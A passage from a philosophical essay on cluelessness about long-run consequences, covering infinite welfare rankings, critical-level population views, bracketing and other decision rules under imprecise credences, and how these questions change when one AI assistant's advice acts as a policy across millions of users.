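A believer in complete rankings could instead say that one ultrafilter is correct, but nobody could say which, because no finite description picks one out. William Zame and Luc Lauwers proved that this problem extends beyond the hyperreals. If a complete ranking counts every improvement to a single life and isn't affected when finitely many people exchange welfare levels, its existence depends on the axiom of choice or a similar principle. Such principles guarantee that certain objects exist without providing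 a way to describe one.

Tarsney and Wilkinson object that a ranking like this would consist of infinitely many facts that have no explanation. That seems a serious problem, but it isn't a contradiction. Realists about counterfactuals already accept basic facts about how untossed coins would have landed, and someone willing to accept those could also accept basic facts about which future is better. The value of an action would then be even harder to discover than the number of coins in the sealed jar, because nobody could write down the rule that determines that value.

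Explicit complete rankings exist if we give up something else. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) constructs one for welfare levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. The better history is the one with fewer lives at the lowest level or, if those numbers are equal, the one with fewer at the next level. But two histories tie if both have infinitely many lives at the lowest level. In a chaotic, endless future both will, so once again the old lady's crossing makes no difference.

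*On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) gives a ranking that counts every improvement. To compare two histories, it finds the earliest generation that is at the lowest welfare level in only one of them, and ranks that history lower. If there is no such generation, it repeats the comparison at the next level up. One generation can therefore outweigh everything that happens later, and swapping two generations' welfare can reverse the result.

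| Ranking | Complete? | Can anyone write it down? | Does every improved life count? | Can two generations swap welfare without changing the value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperreal totals with one ultrafilter | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fewest lives at the lowest level | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Earliest generation at the lowest level | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

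Tarsney and Wilkinson note that theories based on average welfare, equality or priority for the worst off face difficulties similar to those of theories that add up welfare. Giving less weight to later lives makes the total over time finite, but doesn't help if the universe is infinite in space. It also has a moral drawback, because at a discount rate of 1% a year, a person living 500 years from now counts for about 1/145 as much as someone alive today. The physics matters more, because if every action has only finitely many effects, the lead can't keep changing forever.

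### How much is an additional life worth?

Even in a finite universe, the two histories contain different people, and almost certainly different numbers of them. Suppose that one has 1,000 more people than the other, all at welfare 5, and is otherwise the same. On the *total view*, any life with welfare above 0 makes the world better, so the extra people add 5,000. On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some level *c*, and the extra people contribute

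1,000 × (5 − *c*).

This is +5,000 if *c* is 0, nothing if *c* is 5 and −5,000 if *c* is 10.

The main reason for choosing a level above 0 is to avoid what Derek Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*. On the total view, 2 trillion people at welfare 1 are better than 10 billion people at welfare 100, because their total is twice as large. With *c* at 10, adding the 2 trillion people makes the world worse. But then adding our 1,000 people at welfare 5, who contribute −5,000, is worse than adding 100 people in misery at welfare −20, who contribute 100 × (−20 − 10) = −3,000. Both results are hard to accept, so some philosophers doubt that there is one exact critical level.

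*Critical-range views* replace the single critical level with a range. As *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates* defines these views, one future is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good for every level in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 10, adding people whose welfare lies between 0 and 10 makes the future neither better nor worse, and not equally good either. Other philosophers hold that there is a single critical level, but that it is indeterminate where in the range it lies. The larger population is then better, worse or equally good, but it is indeterminate which.

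Bossert, Cato and Kamaga stress in *The structure of critical sets* (2025) that the range used in the definition can differ from the set of welfare levels at which an extra person makes two futures incomparable. For example, a person at welfare exactly 0 contributes nothing if *c* is 0 and a negative amount if *c* is higher, so adding that person is worse even though 0 belongs to the range.

For the choice at the crossing, only net differences matter. If helping leads to Δ*N* more people and Δ*W* more welfare over all time, it is better by Δ*W* − *c*Δ*N*. With 800 more people and 4,000 more welfare, this difference falls from +4,000 to −4,000 as *c* goes from 0 to 10, and the old lady's 10 units are too few to make the answer definite. With 12,000 more welfare, an average of 15 for each extra person, the difference falls from +12,000 to +4,000, so helping is definitely better. Some comparisons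 are therefore definite even with a critical range, and the range matters much less if future lives go very well.

Oddly, the range means that adding people can stop a benefit to others from making a future definitely better. Suppose the future with 1,000 more people at welfare 5 also contains a benefit of 3,000 for people who exist in both futures. The comparison now runs from −2,000 to +8,000, so this future is not definitely better, though the benefit alone would have made it so. Critics call this kind of neutrality "greedy". Even adding lives that contain nothing good or bad can have this effect. A thousand such lives, at welfare 0, contribute between −10,000 and 0, so the same benefit of 3,000 no longer makes the future definitely better.

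Defenders of a definite ranking can therefore reject the range. In *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, Nebel (2015) argues that a difference in numbers isn't enough to make two populations incommensurable, and suggests a version of the total view that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. The 1,000 people definitely make the future better on the ordinary total view, and definitely make it worse on the average view if everyone else's average is above 5. Someone who can't decide between these theories doesn't know which future is better, but this uncertainty is no reason to think there is no answer.

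Rejecting the range may not remove all the indefiniteness. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* traces what remains to the exchange rates between different goods and bads. Suppose one history contains 100 more units of knowledge and the other 100 fewer units of pain, for the same people. If a unit of knowledge is worth anything from half a unit of pain relief to two units, the difference in value between the first history and the second runs from −50 to +100 units of pain relief. Two histories with equal populations could then lack a definite order, even with a single critical level. Anyone who thinks all goods have exact exchange rates will disagree.

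Gambles provide another argument against critical ranges. Suppose a coin toss will make the future population larger or smaller by 1,000 people at welfare 5, and someone alive today gains 10 either way. Whatever *c* is, the two changes in population cancel on average, so the gamble has an expected value of +10 and is better than leaving things alone. But with a critical range from 0 to 10, neither outcome is better than leaving things alone. Anyone who thinks a gamble can't be better than a sure thing unless at least one of its outcomes is better has to give up either the range or this way of evaluating gambles.

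## How can one choose when neither option is definitely better?

The person at the roadside has to do something, even if Hájek is right that there is no fact about whether helping or going to the pub would lead to a better future.

According to Hare, what someone objectively ought to do can mean either what an all-knowing, rational being with appropriate concerns would want her to do or what she has most reason to do. He argues that these are sometimes different actions.

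In an invented case, a woman can spin a wheel with 40 sectors. If it stops on one of the 39 red sectors, a sick stranger gets a cure, and if it stops on the black one, the stranger gets worse. She spins and it stops on black. A being who knew in advance that it would stop there would have wanted her not to spin, yet she had most reason to spin. If she doesn't spin, there is no result for the being to know, only the odds. So what the being knows about spinning depends on whether she spins, while she can weigh her reasons before she decides.

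If she refuses to spin, it seems clear she should regret it. In *No fact of the middle*, Khoo (2022) uses regret to argue against basic facts about what would have happened. If such facts existed, nobody would know them, so people wouldn't know whether regret was fitting in cases where they plainly do. Here, for all anyone could tell, the wheel would have stopped on black, so refusing spared the stranger. A realist could answer that regret should depend on the odds, not the unknown result. On either view, the person who helped the old lady can regret a lost evening with friends, but she has no reason to regret missing a better future.

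### Three criteria for the same donation

The donor who is considering mosquito nets faces a similar difficulty. In the earlier example, the difference in expected value between the nets and the alternative ran from −300 to +500, depending on which probability function in her credence set we used. Greaves compares three criteria for such cases:

| Criterion | An option is permissible if it is best on | May she buy the nets? | May she choose the alternative? |
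|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | at least one function | Yes | Yes |
| Restrictive | every function | No | No |
| Supervaluational | every function (if it is best on only some, there is no fact about whether it is permissible) | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

Under the restrictive criterion, the donor acts wrongly whatever she does, which is hard to accept when she did nothing to get into this position. Under the liberal criterion, she may do either, as she may under maximality when there are only two options. But someone who is torn over the nets doesn't feel free to choose as she likes.

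That discomfort is why Greaves leans towards the supervaluational criterion. On every function, at least one of the two options is best, so it is definitely true that the agent may do one of them. But there is no fact about which, so the criterion provides no guidance for choosing between them. Mogensen, who relied on maximality to argue that the agent may choose either, concludes that we have no compelling decision theory that fits a long-term perspective without downplaying how deep our uncertainty is.

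### Trading down

A common objection to leaving options unranked is that it can make a person worse off with no compensating gain. Suppose the donor is about to buy improved nets, which are worth 10 more than ordinary ones on every function. Someone offers to move her money to the alternative, and she may accept, because neither option is definitely better. She may then accept a second offer, to move it from the alternative to ordinary nets, for the same reason. She ends up with ordinary nets when she could have bought the improved ones. Philosophers call such a sequence a *money pump*.

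She can avoid this by choosing one function and sticking to it. If she acts as though the side effect has a 0.6 probability of being good, she keeps the improved nets. If she acts as though the probability is 0.4, she switches to the alternative and stays with it.

Wlodek Rabinowicz offers a less arbitrary reply that assesses whole plans, and *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) adopts it. A plan is permissible only if the agent never has a reason to abandon it along the way, and if no other plan that meets this condition leads to something better. "Switch to the alternative, then to ordinary nets" fails at the start, because she could keep the improved nets. "Switch to the alternative and stay there" passes. J. R. G. Williams, among others, has developed similar ideas for choices where the facts are indeterminate.

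The reply makes past options matter. Two donors may both be choosing between the alternative and ordinary nets, but only the one who earlier gave up improved nets has to refuse the ordinary ones. That is a little odd, since both donors can still bring about the same outcomes. It seems a minor drawback, because she never has to choose an option that is definitely worse than another available one.

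### A dollar in an opaque box

Hare raised another puzzle in 2010. Someone has no preference between two very different prizes, say a holiday and a painting, and adding a dollar to either wouldn't change that. A fair coin decides which prize goes in the left-hand box and which in the right, and she can't see inside. Someone else then adds a dollar to the right-hand box.

It seems obvious that she should take the right-hand box, which offers the same chance of each prize and a dollar as well. But she also knows that, however the coin landed, she would lose her preference for that box if she looked inside both. She would find either a holiday and a dollar on the right and a painting on the left, or a painting and a dollar on the right and a holiday on the left, and a dollar isn't enough to decide between the two prizes.

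Under Maximality, she should take the box with the dollar if we represent her lack of preference by a set of functions that rank the prizes differently. On every function, each box is worth the average of the two prizes, plus a dollar for the right-hand box. Hare's distinction also applies here, since an all-knowing being would see what is in the boxes and might not care which she took, but she has most reason to take the one with the dollar.

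This seems the right answer, though it means giving up the attractive principle that people should defer to what they would prefer if they knew more. It also supports helping the old lady at the crossing. If the huge distant effects are as likely to favour one option as the other, her safety is a reason to help, just as the extra dollar is a reason to choose the option that includes it. The donor can't rely on the same reasoning, because a fair coin didn't determine whether nets have good or bad effects on later generations.

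### Setting aside the people one is clueless about

Many people would say that the donor should decide based only on the effects she understands. *Bracketing* is a way of doing this, and Kollin and colleagues give two precise versions of it. They illustrate both with the choice between nets and wishes, using three beneficiaries: a child who would otherwise die of malaria, a child who wants a wish, and future generations.

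| | Child at risk of malaria | Child who wants a wish | Future generations if resources run out | Future generations if resources last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if she pays for the wish. If she buys nets, suppose it could be anything from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value for future generations is then 5 with the wish and anything from −70 to 35 with the nets. Adding the children gives 6 for the wish and from −60 to 45 for the nets, so neither is definitely better overall. (Kollin and colleagues start the range at 0.3 instead of 0.1. But then the nets are never better for future generations on any function, and the donor isn't clueless about them.)

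In *bottom-up bracketing*, the donor considers each beneficiary separately. The nets are definitely better for the first child and the wish is definitely better for the second, but neither is definitely better for future generations. So the donor leaves out future generations and adds up the effects on the two children, which favor the nets by 10 to 1.

*Top-down bracketing* compares the options using the largest groups for which the comparison is definite, meaning groups that can't be enlarged without making it indefinite. Here the only such group is the two children, so the nets again rank higher. If there are several such groups, one option ranks higher only if it is better for at least one of them and worse for none.

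The two versions can conflict. In the next case, the agent has no idea how likely an event is, so her credence set includes every probability from 0 to 1.

| | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cat 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cat 10 |
| Option B | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cat 20 | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cat 0 |

Ann is definitely better off with A. Ben does better with A if the event's probability is above 2/3 and with B if it is below. Cat does better with A if the probability is below 1/3 and with B if it is above. Bottom-up bracketing therefore leaves out Ben and Cat and selects A because it is better for Ann. But the total is 20 with B and 11 with A, whether or not the event happens. So bottom-up bracketing violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that an option is better if its total is better in every possible case.

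Kollin and colleagues reject it for that reason. Top-down bracketing chooses B, because the comparison is definite when all three people are counted together. It agrees with expected value whenever every function in the credence set gives the same ranking, and sets people aside only when the rankings differ.

Kollin and colleagues conclude that people who want to do good should generally focus on the near term. They accept that we sometimes know less about an immediate effect than about a distant one, but think we are usually more clueless about people in the far future. If so, bracketing gives people a positive reason to prefer an action with clear benefits now, such as paying for nets, as well as leaving long-term projects without support.

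### Choices that go round in a circle

Both versions of bracketing can rank X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. In this example, the event's probability could again be anything from 0 to 1.

| | Ann | Ben if the event happens | Ben if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Neither X nor Y is definitely better for Ben, so only Ann's interests count, and X ranks above Y because it is better for her. Y ranks above Z for the same reason. But Z is better for Ben than X by 8 or 10, and worse for Ann by only 2, so Z ranks above X. The ranking is circular because Ben's interests count only when X is compared with Z.

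Kollin and colleagues propose a rule that permits all three options when they are available at once. A sequence of offers is more troublesome. Suppose the agent has X and can swap it for X−, which is slightly worse for everyone. If she refuses, she can later swap X for Y, and if she refuses that too, she can swap X for Z. Working backwards, she expects to take Z over X at the last step, and so to take Y over Z at the step before. Her choice at the start is then between X− and Y. Bracketing ranks X− above Y because Ann gets almost 2 instead of 1. So she swaps X for X−, although everyone would have been better off if she had kept X.

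To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues apply Rabinowicz's test before bracketing. Z has a definitely higher total than X or X−, and the agent can reach it by waiting, so the test rules out plans that end in X or X−. That leaves Y and Z, and bracketing selects Y. The agent avoids the pointless loss, but she chooses Y over X−, which bracketing alone would recommend against. Kollin and colleagues accept this because they put agreement with definite judgements about the total first. They aren't confident that their rule is the best one, and suspect it sometimes fails to recommend gathering information that would be worth having.

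This answer works against money pumps, but the options are still ranked in a circle, so bracketing can't assign them values that would let us rank them all. One suggestion is to read it as a theory of what to choose. That is enough for the donor to choose, but it won't give her action the definite value that a consequentialist hoped to find.

### Whose interests are definite?

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held an essay competition on DiGiovanni's argument that considering total consequences gives nobody a reason to prefer one action to another. The judges of the 76 entries were Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, so entrants had to persuade people who had helped to develop the problem. The judges awarded $2,500 for first place and $1,500 for each of two joint second places, but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional answer. They saw some promise in the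 winning essays but hadn't significantly changed their minds.

*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a winning essay by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), defends the rejected version of bracketing. In the case with Ann, Ben and Cat, Ann could object if the agent chose B, but neither Ben nor Cat could object to A, since neither knows which option would be better for them. The essay argues that if reasons to help come from individual people, we should first ask what each person has reason to want and only then add up the answers.

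*Impartial Partially* supports this with an example of Shelly Kagan's. Infinitely many people are at welfare levels …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, one at each level. If each person gains 100 units, there is still exactly one person at each level, so someone who looks only at the overall pattern sees no improvement, even though everyone is much better off.

This is a good reason to keep track of individuals, but it doesn't show that Ann should decide the other case. Whatever happens, B gives 20 to someone who would get nothing from A, though we don't know whether that person is Ben or Cat.

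One of the judges made this point by inventing the name "Twiggy" for whoever would get 20 from B. Choosing A is definitely worse for Twiggy. If we also invent a name for whoever would get 10 from A, everybody has a definite preference. Compared with A, B gives Ann 1 less, the second person 10 less and Twiggy 20 more, so B is better by 9 in total. Bottom-up bracketing therefore gives opposite answers depending on whether we identify people by their ordinary names or by what would happen to them.

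Ordinary names aren't available for most distant effects, because most people in the far future will exist only if the agent chooses one option rather than the other. In a comment on the essay, Clifton imagines a happy person, Alice, who will exist only if the agent chooses A. If not existing counts as welfare 0, Alice is definitely better off with A. But other people would exist only if the agent chose B, and adding up the welfare of all these people makes the comparison indefinite again.

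*Impartial Partially* doubts that someone who never exists has any level of welfare, even zero. That would let us set Alice aside if her life would be happy. But the author doesn't want to do so if her life would be full of suffering, because she would then have reason to object to being created. If option A also saves someone from malaria, the author accepts that there may be no definite answer about which option to choose.

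Another approach is to treat regions of space and time as the beneficiaries. "Southern Germany in the year 3000" exists whichever option the agent chooses, so we can compare what happens there. This makes it much easier to set the far future aside, but as Clifton points out, places don't seem to matter morally. DiGiovanni, who is also inclined to favour the bottom-up version, thinks short episodes in people's lives are more plausible sources of reasons than whole people. But he doubts that the best-motivated versions of bracketing will give much guidance. Nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we remain clueless about whether the good outweighs the bad.

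### A sure 40 or two opposite bets

The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives another argument, which doesn't involve setting anyone aside. Suppose an agent can say only that the probability of some claim is between 0.1 and 0.9. She can bet on it and produce 100 units of good if it is true, bet against it and produce 100 if it is false, or produce 40 for certain.

| Probability that the claim is true | Bet that it's true | Bet that it's false | Sure 40 | Toss a coin to choose a bet |
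|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

If only the first three options exist, maximality permits the sure 40, because neither bet beats it on every function. But the 40 is never the best option, because one bet or the other is always worth at least 50. Greaves's liberal criterion therefore rules it out.

Now add the option of tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets. If the claim has probability *p*, this is worth

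0.5 × 100*p* + 0.5 × 100(1 − *p*) = 50,

whatever *p* is. The coin toss beats the sure 40 on every function, so maximality rules out the 40 as well. Thornley uses a general theorem: given some technical conditions, if an option isn't best on any function, some lottery over the other options beats it on all of them. So people who care only about the total good can be justified in preferring some actions to others, however clueless they are about each bet.

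Thornley proposes that clueless people never choose an option that is best on none of their probability functions, and that they may choose any option that is uniquely best on at least one. Instead of tossing a coin, an agent could ask herself what probability she would name if forced to, and do whatever is best on that. As he says, this brings clueless people almost back to where they started, choosing a probability function and maximising expected value.

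But if the coin lands heads, she is left with the bet that the claim is true, which she no longer has any reason to prefer to the sure 40. The same is true if it lands tails. Clifton thinks nobody should have to prefer a lottery under these conditions, although he admits he has no rule that avoids this without unacceptable drawbacks. The same problem arose with the dollar in the opaque box, where a sensible preference also disappeared once the agent learned more. Someone who takes the dollar therefore has some reason to accept the coin toss too.

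It is also hard to tell which real actions are not best on any function. Thornley suggested that giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation is one, because careful reflection could hardly show that $5 was better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A reader objected that a cent may make no difference, so all three could tie for best. Thornley accepted the objection. He still thinks the $5 donation is not best on any function, but the donor now has to ask whether reflection could ever rank it best among all her options, which is a much harder question.

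Clifton's main reservation is that being best on one function is very weak support, since the same option may be terrible on another. In his example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company may be best on one function but terrible on another, which says the person should leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. If common-sense morality clearly favours some other course, it seems strange for such weak support to override it. Thornley's argument shows that an undecided person can still make mistakes, but it doesn't show that the remaining options are good.

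### Better to a degree

Magnus Vinding, another of the winners, objects to maximality itself. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), he describes a group of beings who will be tortured for life unless the agent does something. On one function in her credence set, acting adds a nanosecond of torture, and on the others it prevents a great deal, up to all of it. Maximality permits her to do nothing, because acting is slightly worse on that one function. If slight evidence then removed the nanosecond, maximality would require her to act.

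Vinding would replace this all-or-nothing verdict with degrees. For an option compared with doing nothing, one of his formulas is

D = (lowest value + highest value) / (highest value − lowest value),

if the lowest value is below zero and the highest above it. If every value is above zero, the option is better to degree 1. Applied to the nets, with the alternative in place of doing nothing, the formula gives:

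| Size of the uncertain side effect | Difference in expected value | Degree to which the nets are better |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | +20 to +180 | 1 |
| 1,000 | −300 to +500 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | −3,900 to +4,100 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | −399,900 to +400,100 | 0.00025 |

The case for the nets therefore weakens gradually as the side effect grows, instead of vanishing at once. Vinding thinks people should follow the best-supported strategies, each in proportion to its support. For now, he suggests doing research that improves our estimates and building up a supply of money and capable people for later, better-informed altruists.

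DiGiovanni answers that the ends of the range are too vague for this. In the last row, lowering the bottom of the range by about 0.05% would make the nets come out worse, and nobody can estimate the effects of nets on the next thousand years that accurately. Vinding accepts that cases near zero may remain unsettled, but expects far fewer of them than under maximality. Whether he is right depends on how lopsided our evidence about the far future is, which he and DiGiovanni disagree about.

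Comparing two actions by the midpoints of their ranges, as Vinding also suggests, causes a different problem. Suppose A is worth 10, 0 and 0 on three functions, and B is worth 4 on all three. A's midpoint is 5 and B's is 4, so A is slightly better by this measure. Now include something that neither action affects, worth 0, 100 and −100 on the three functions. A's values become 10, 100 and −100, with a midpoint of 0, while B's become 4, 104 and −96, with a midpoint of 4. B now ranks higher, although the difference between the actions hasn't changed on any function.

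Clifton raised this objection, which is serious for anyone who is clueless about the future, because so much of the future will be the same whatever the agent does. Vinding replies that it may be reasonable for the background to matter when we compare expectations about everything. We could avoid the reversal by taking the midpoint of the *differences* between A and B, but that method can rank options in a circle, as bracketing does. The torture case remains a problem for maximality, but these difficulties suggest that any rule that ranks more options than maximality will have its own strange results.

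### Other reasons to choose

Even if the total consequences give the agent no guidance, she may have other reasons for choosing one option. We can't decide whether to kick a puppy by considering total consequences, since the kick might inspire a bystander to prevent a catastrophe or to cause one, but almost everyone feels that kicking it would be wrong. In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, DiGiovanni (2025) applies bracketing to whole moral views as well as to people. If the view that counts all consequences gives no guidance on a choice, we set it aside and follow the views that do.

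Bracketing is different from averaging the views. Suppose someone gives equal weight to her conscience, which makes kicking the puppy worse by 10, and to total consequences, which make it anything from 1,000 worse to 1,000 better. The average runs from −505 to +495, so the wide range for total consequences leaves her with no answer, even though her conscience alone gives a clear one. Bracketing sets the total consequences aside, leaving only the −10, so she doesn't kick the puppy. The result is sensible, but her reason is no longer that leaving the puppy alone makes the world better overall.

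David Thorstad and Mogensen recommended in 2020 that clueless people use *heuristics*, simple procedures that leave out much of the information, including long-term effects. They argue that it can be rational to follow a good procedure even if we can't show that each resulting choice is best. The person at the roadside could follow the rule "Help people who need it when you easily can" and avoid an impossible calculation. Since nobody can check how good a procedure's total consequences have been, the proposal is more convincing if people judge procedures by observable results, such as whether they prevent suffering nearby.

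William MacAskill and Mogensen argue in their "paralysis argument" that following rules about rights and harm is actually more dangerous, though it may seem safer. Many non-consequentialists think that causing harm is worse than failing to provide an equal benefit. In the random-walk model, helping the old lady has a million distant effects of 1 unit each, about half of them harmful. If harms that the agent causes count double, the expected sum is 500,000 − 2 × 500,000 = −500,000, and the old lady's 10 units hardly matter. Going to the pub is just as bad. If the theory treats whatever happens while the agent sits still as something she merely allows, she should do as little as possible for the rest of her life.

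MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising response is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. This doesn't much help someone who has no idea which actions improve it. She could instead exclude harms that result from other people's free choices, but that still leaves the accidents and illnesses that follow from small changes in timing.

Not knowing who the victims will be isn't enough reason for her to ignore these harms. Someone who poisons a reservoir doesn't know who his victims will be either, and he clearly does wrong. But the poison makes things worse in expectation for everyone who drinks the water, whereas stopping at the crossing is as likely to save any given stranger from an accident as to cause one. A ban on making anyone's prospects worse would therefore forbid the poisoning and still let her help the old lady.

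## What changes when one AI system decides for millions of people?

The person at the roadside chooses once, and her choice has little to do with what strangers do at other crossings. An AI assistant with millions of users, by contrast, runs every conversation on a copy of the same model, so an answer that is likely in one conversation will usually be likely in similar ones.

Suppose people with two similar job offers ask an AI assistant which to accept, and it recommends the one nearer home nine times out of ten. Even if nobody at the company that built the assistant intended this, it is a *policy*, which Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, define as a probability distribution over actions, given the state of the world. If the company retrains the model, the rate may change to five times out of ten for everyone at once.

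Card and Smith's paper is an early link between the philosophy of unforeseeable consequences and machine learning. They draw on Cowen's reply to the problem, and they compare *rule consequentialism*, the view that people should follow whichever rules would have the best consequences, with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. The two have almost the same mathematical form. In both, the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

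v(s₁) + γ × v(s₂) + γ² × v(s₃) + …

Here v(s₁) is the value of the world's state after one step, v(s₂) its value after two, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Card and Smith argue that common fairness tests for lending algorithms in effect set γ to 0, because they consider only the immediate results for the applicants.

If the effects of separate answers add up, judging the policy gives the same verdict as judging one answer, since ten million times a positive number is positive. The verdicts can differ when the answers interact. A navigation app can save one driver five minutes by sending her down a side street, but sending every driver there causes a traffic jam.

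### Ten million small gains

Suppose that taking the nearer job has a foreseeable benefit of 0.01 units on average, mostly from a shorter commute. It also has effects that nobody can foresee, such as whom the person meets at work and marries. Suppose these effects are independent from person to person, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10. For one person, the foreseeable benefit is a thousandth of a standard deviation, so the nearer job has only a 50.04% chance of being better overall.

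Over ten million decisions, the foreseeable benefits add up to 100,000. The standard deviation of the unforeseen effects grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, as in a random walk, so it reaches about 31,600. The total benefit is more than three times that, so the probability that the policy makes things better is about 99.9%. Someone who thinks a very high chance is enough to make a counterfactual true could say that the opposite policy would have led to a worse result, although nobody could say this about any one person's choice.

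But if ten million people take jobs nearer home, large cities may grow more slowly. That might mean fewer inventions, or more time for parents to spend with their children. Suppose this shared side effect changes the value of each decision by 0.02, and nobody knows whether it is good or bad. Over ten million decisions, it adds up to a gain or loss of 200,000, twice the foreseeable benefit.

| Number of decisions | Probability that the policy is better, with no shared side effect | If the side effect is good | If the side effect is bad |
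|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.04% | 50.12% | 49.96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 62% | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 84% | 99.9% | 16% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.9% | almost 100% | 0.08% |

A large number of decisions averages out the separate accidents of people's lives, but not the effects that the decisions have in common. These shared effects can be too small to notice in any one life. A shared effect of 0.02, against a standard deviation of 10, gives a correlation of four in a million between the unforeseen effects of any two decisions.

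If the side effect is equally likely to be good or bad, the policy still has an expected value of +100,000, and a believer in expected value should keep it. But finding out which it is becomes more valuable with scale. Someone who knew could avoid a loss half the time. On average, that saves 0.005 for a single user, which isn't worth a minute's research, but 50,000 for ten million users.

Scale doesn't help if the evidence supports no single probability, as with the mosquito nets. If *p* is the probability that the side effect is good, each decision has an expected value of 0.04*p* − 0.01. With *p* anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, this runs from −0.002 to +0.022. For ten million decisions, the total expected value runs from −20,000 to +220,000, so it could still be positive or negative.

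### All the decisions change the same history

All ten million decisions affect the same history, but the calculation adds up each person's unforeseen effects as if they were separate. A child may exist only because one user took a certain job, another moved away and a third missed a party. If we consider the users one at a time, the child's whole life is an effect of each of the three choices, so adding up the effects counts that life three times.

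The problem is worse for the distant future. A single short delay eventually changes who is born everywhere, so ten million delays can't change ten million times as many people. We might instead suppose that the values of the two resulting histories differ by an amount with a standard deviation of a billion, however many people take the advice. The foreseeable benefit of 100,000 is then a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation, and the probability that the policy is better is 50.004%. Repeating the decision still helps, because the benefit grows while the standard deviation stays the same, but the assistant would need to make about 300 billion such decisions to raise the probability to 99.9%.

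The billion is arbitrary, and nobody knows the right figure. The original calculation is more believable for effects over a few years, when most users' lives are still fairly separate, than for the total value that consequentialists care about.

### Do AI systems go wrong together?

Computer scientists call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with planting a single crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it mathematically in 2021. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises their result as showing that welfare can fall when many firms adopt one algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative each firm has, because the firms then make the same mistakes. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues measured how often separately deployed systems, especially those that share components, reject the same people.

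Language models seem to agree with one another even when they have a reason not to. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* describes 2026 experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which games rewarded players for choosing differently from one another. Human players varied their choices, while language models kept making similar ones. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that several agents built on one model can all fail on the same unusual input, and that their agreement then makes the wrong answer look reliable.

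*When Shippers Become Algorithms* also examines a freight market in which language models choose for shippers, and prices, capacity and ratings respond to their choices. On the first day, the models agreed about as strongly as expected from earlier research. How long the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions rather than on which models took part. If the models all favor the same carrier, its price rises and some of them choose another, so a shared tendency doesn't always have a lasting effect.

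Raghavan has since argued that the dangers are smaller than many people think. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider the fear that if every employer uses the same hiring algorithm, a person it rates badly will never find work. Suppose three candidates apply for two jobs, at firms that hire one after the other. A single shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and a given candidate comes last, and so gets no job, in two of them. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 pairs of rankings, and the same candidate gets no job in 12. If all rankings are equally likely, the probability of getting no job is one in three in both cases. Two people are hired whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing one may change who they are.

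Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that a single algorithm wastes information. Several algorithms that make different mistakes can correct one another, and they are also more likely to try out unfamiliar kinds of candidate. Combining them into one system could provide much of this benefit, but it is unclear whether this is practical. Monoculture may also make discrimination easier to find and remove, because every decision comes from the same ranking.

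Their reply to the first fear works because something outside the algorithms fixes the number of jobs, but nothing similar fixes how many people leave large cities when an assistant recommends working near home. Such side effects grow as more people take the same advice, at least until prices or other institutions counteract them.

A case of an AI system that did good at first and then did greater harm through its later effects would be stronger evidence, but there seems to be no well-documented one. The nearest example in Card and Smith's paper is the subprime mortgage crisis, which concerned lending policies in general. Easier credit let people buy homes, and for a while this seemed to benefit both borrowers and banks. When house prices fell across the United States, many loans failed together. A bank that had assumed its borrowers would default independently had made the same mistake as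 someone who stops at the 99.9% above.

That reversal took only a few years, and everyone could see it afterwards. It shows that a shared effect can overturn a benefit that appears in each separate decision. But it is not evidence about whether a policy's effects over several centuries tend to be good or bad.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI compared its models' risks to those of "any system that interacts with hundreds of millions of users" (OpenAI, 2025). It asked models to take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. When two of the Model Spec's highest-level principles conflict, the model should do nothing by default.

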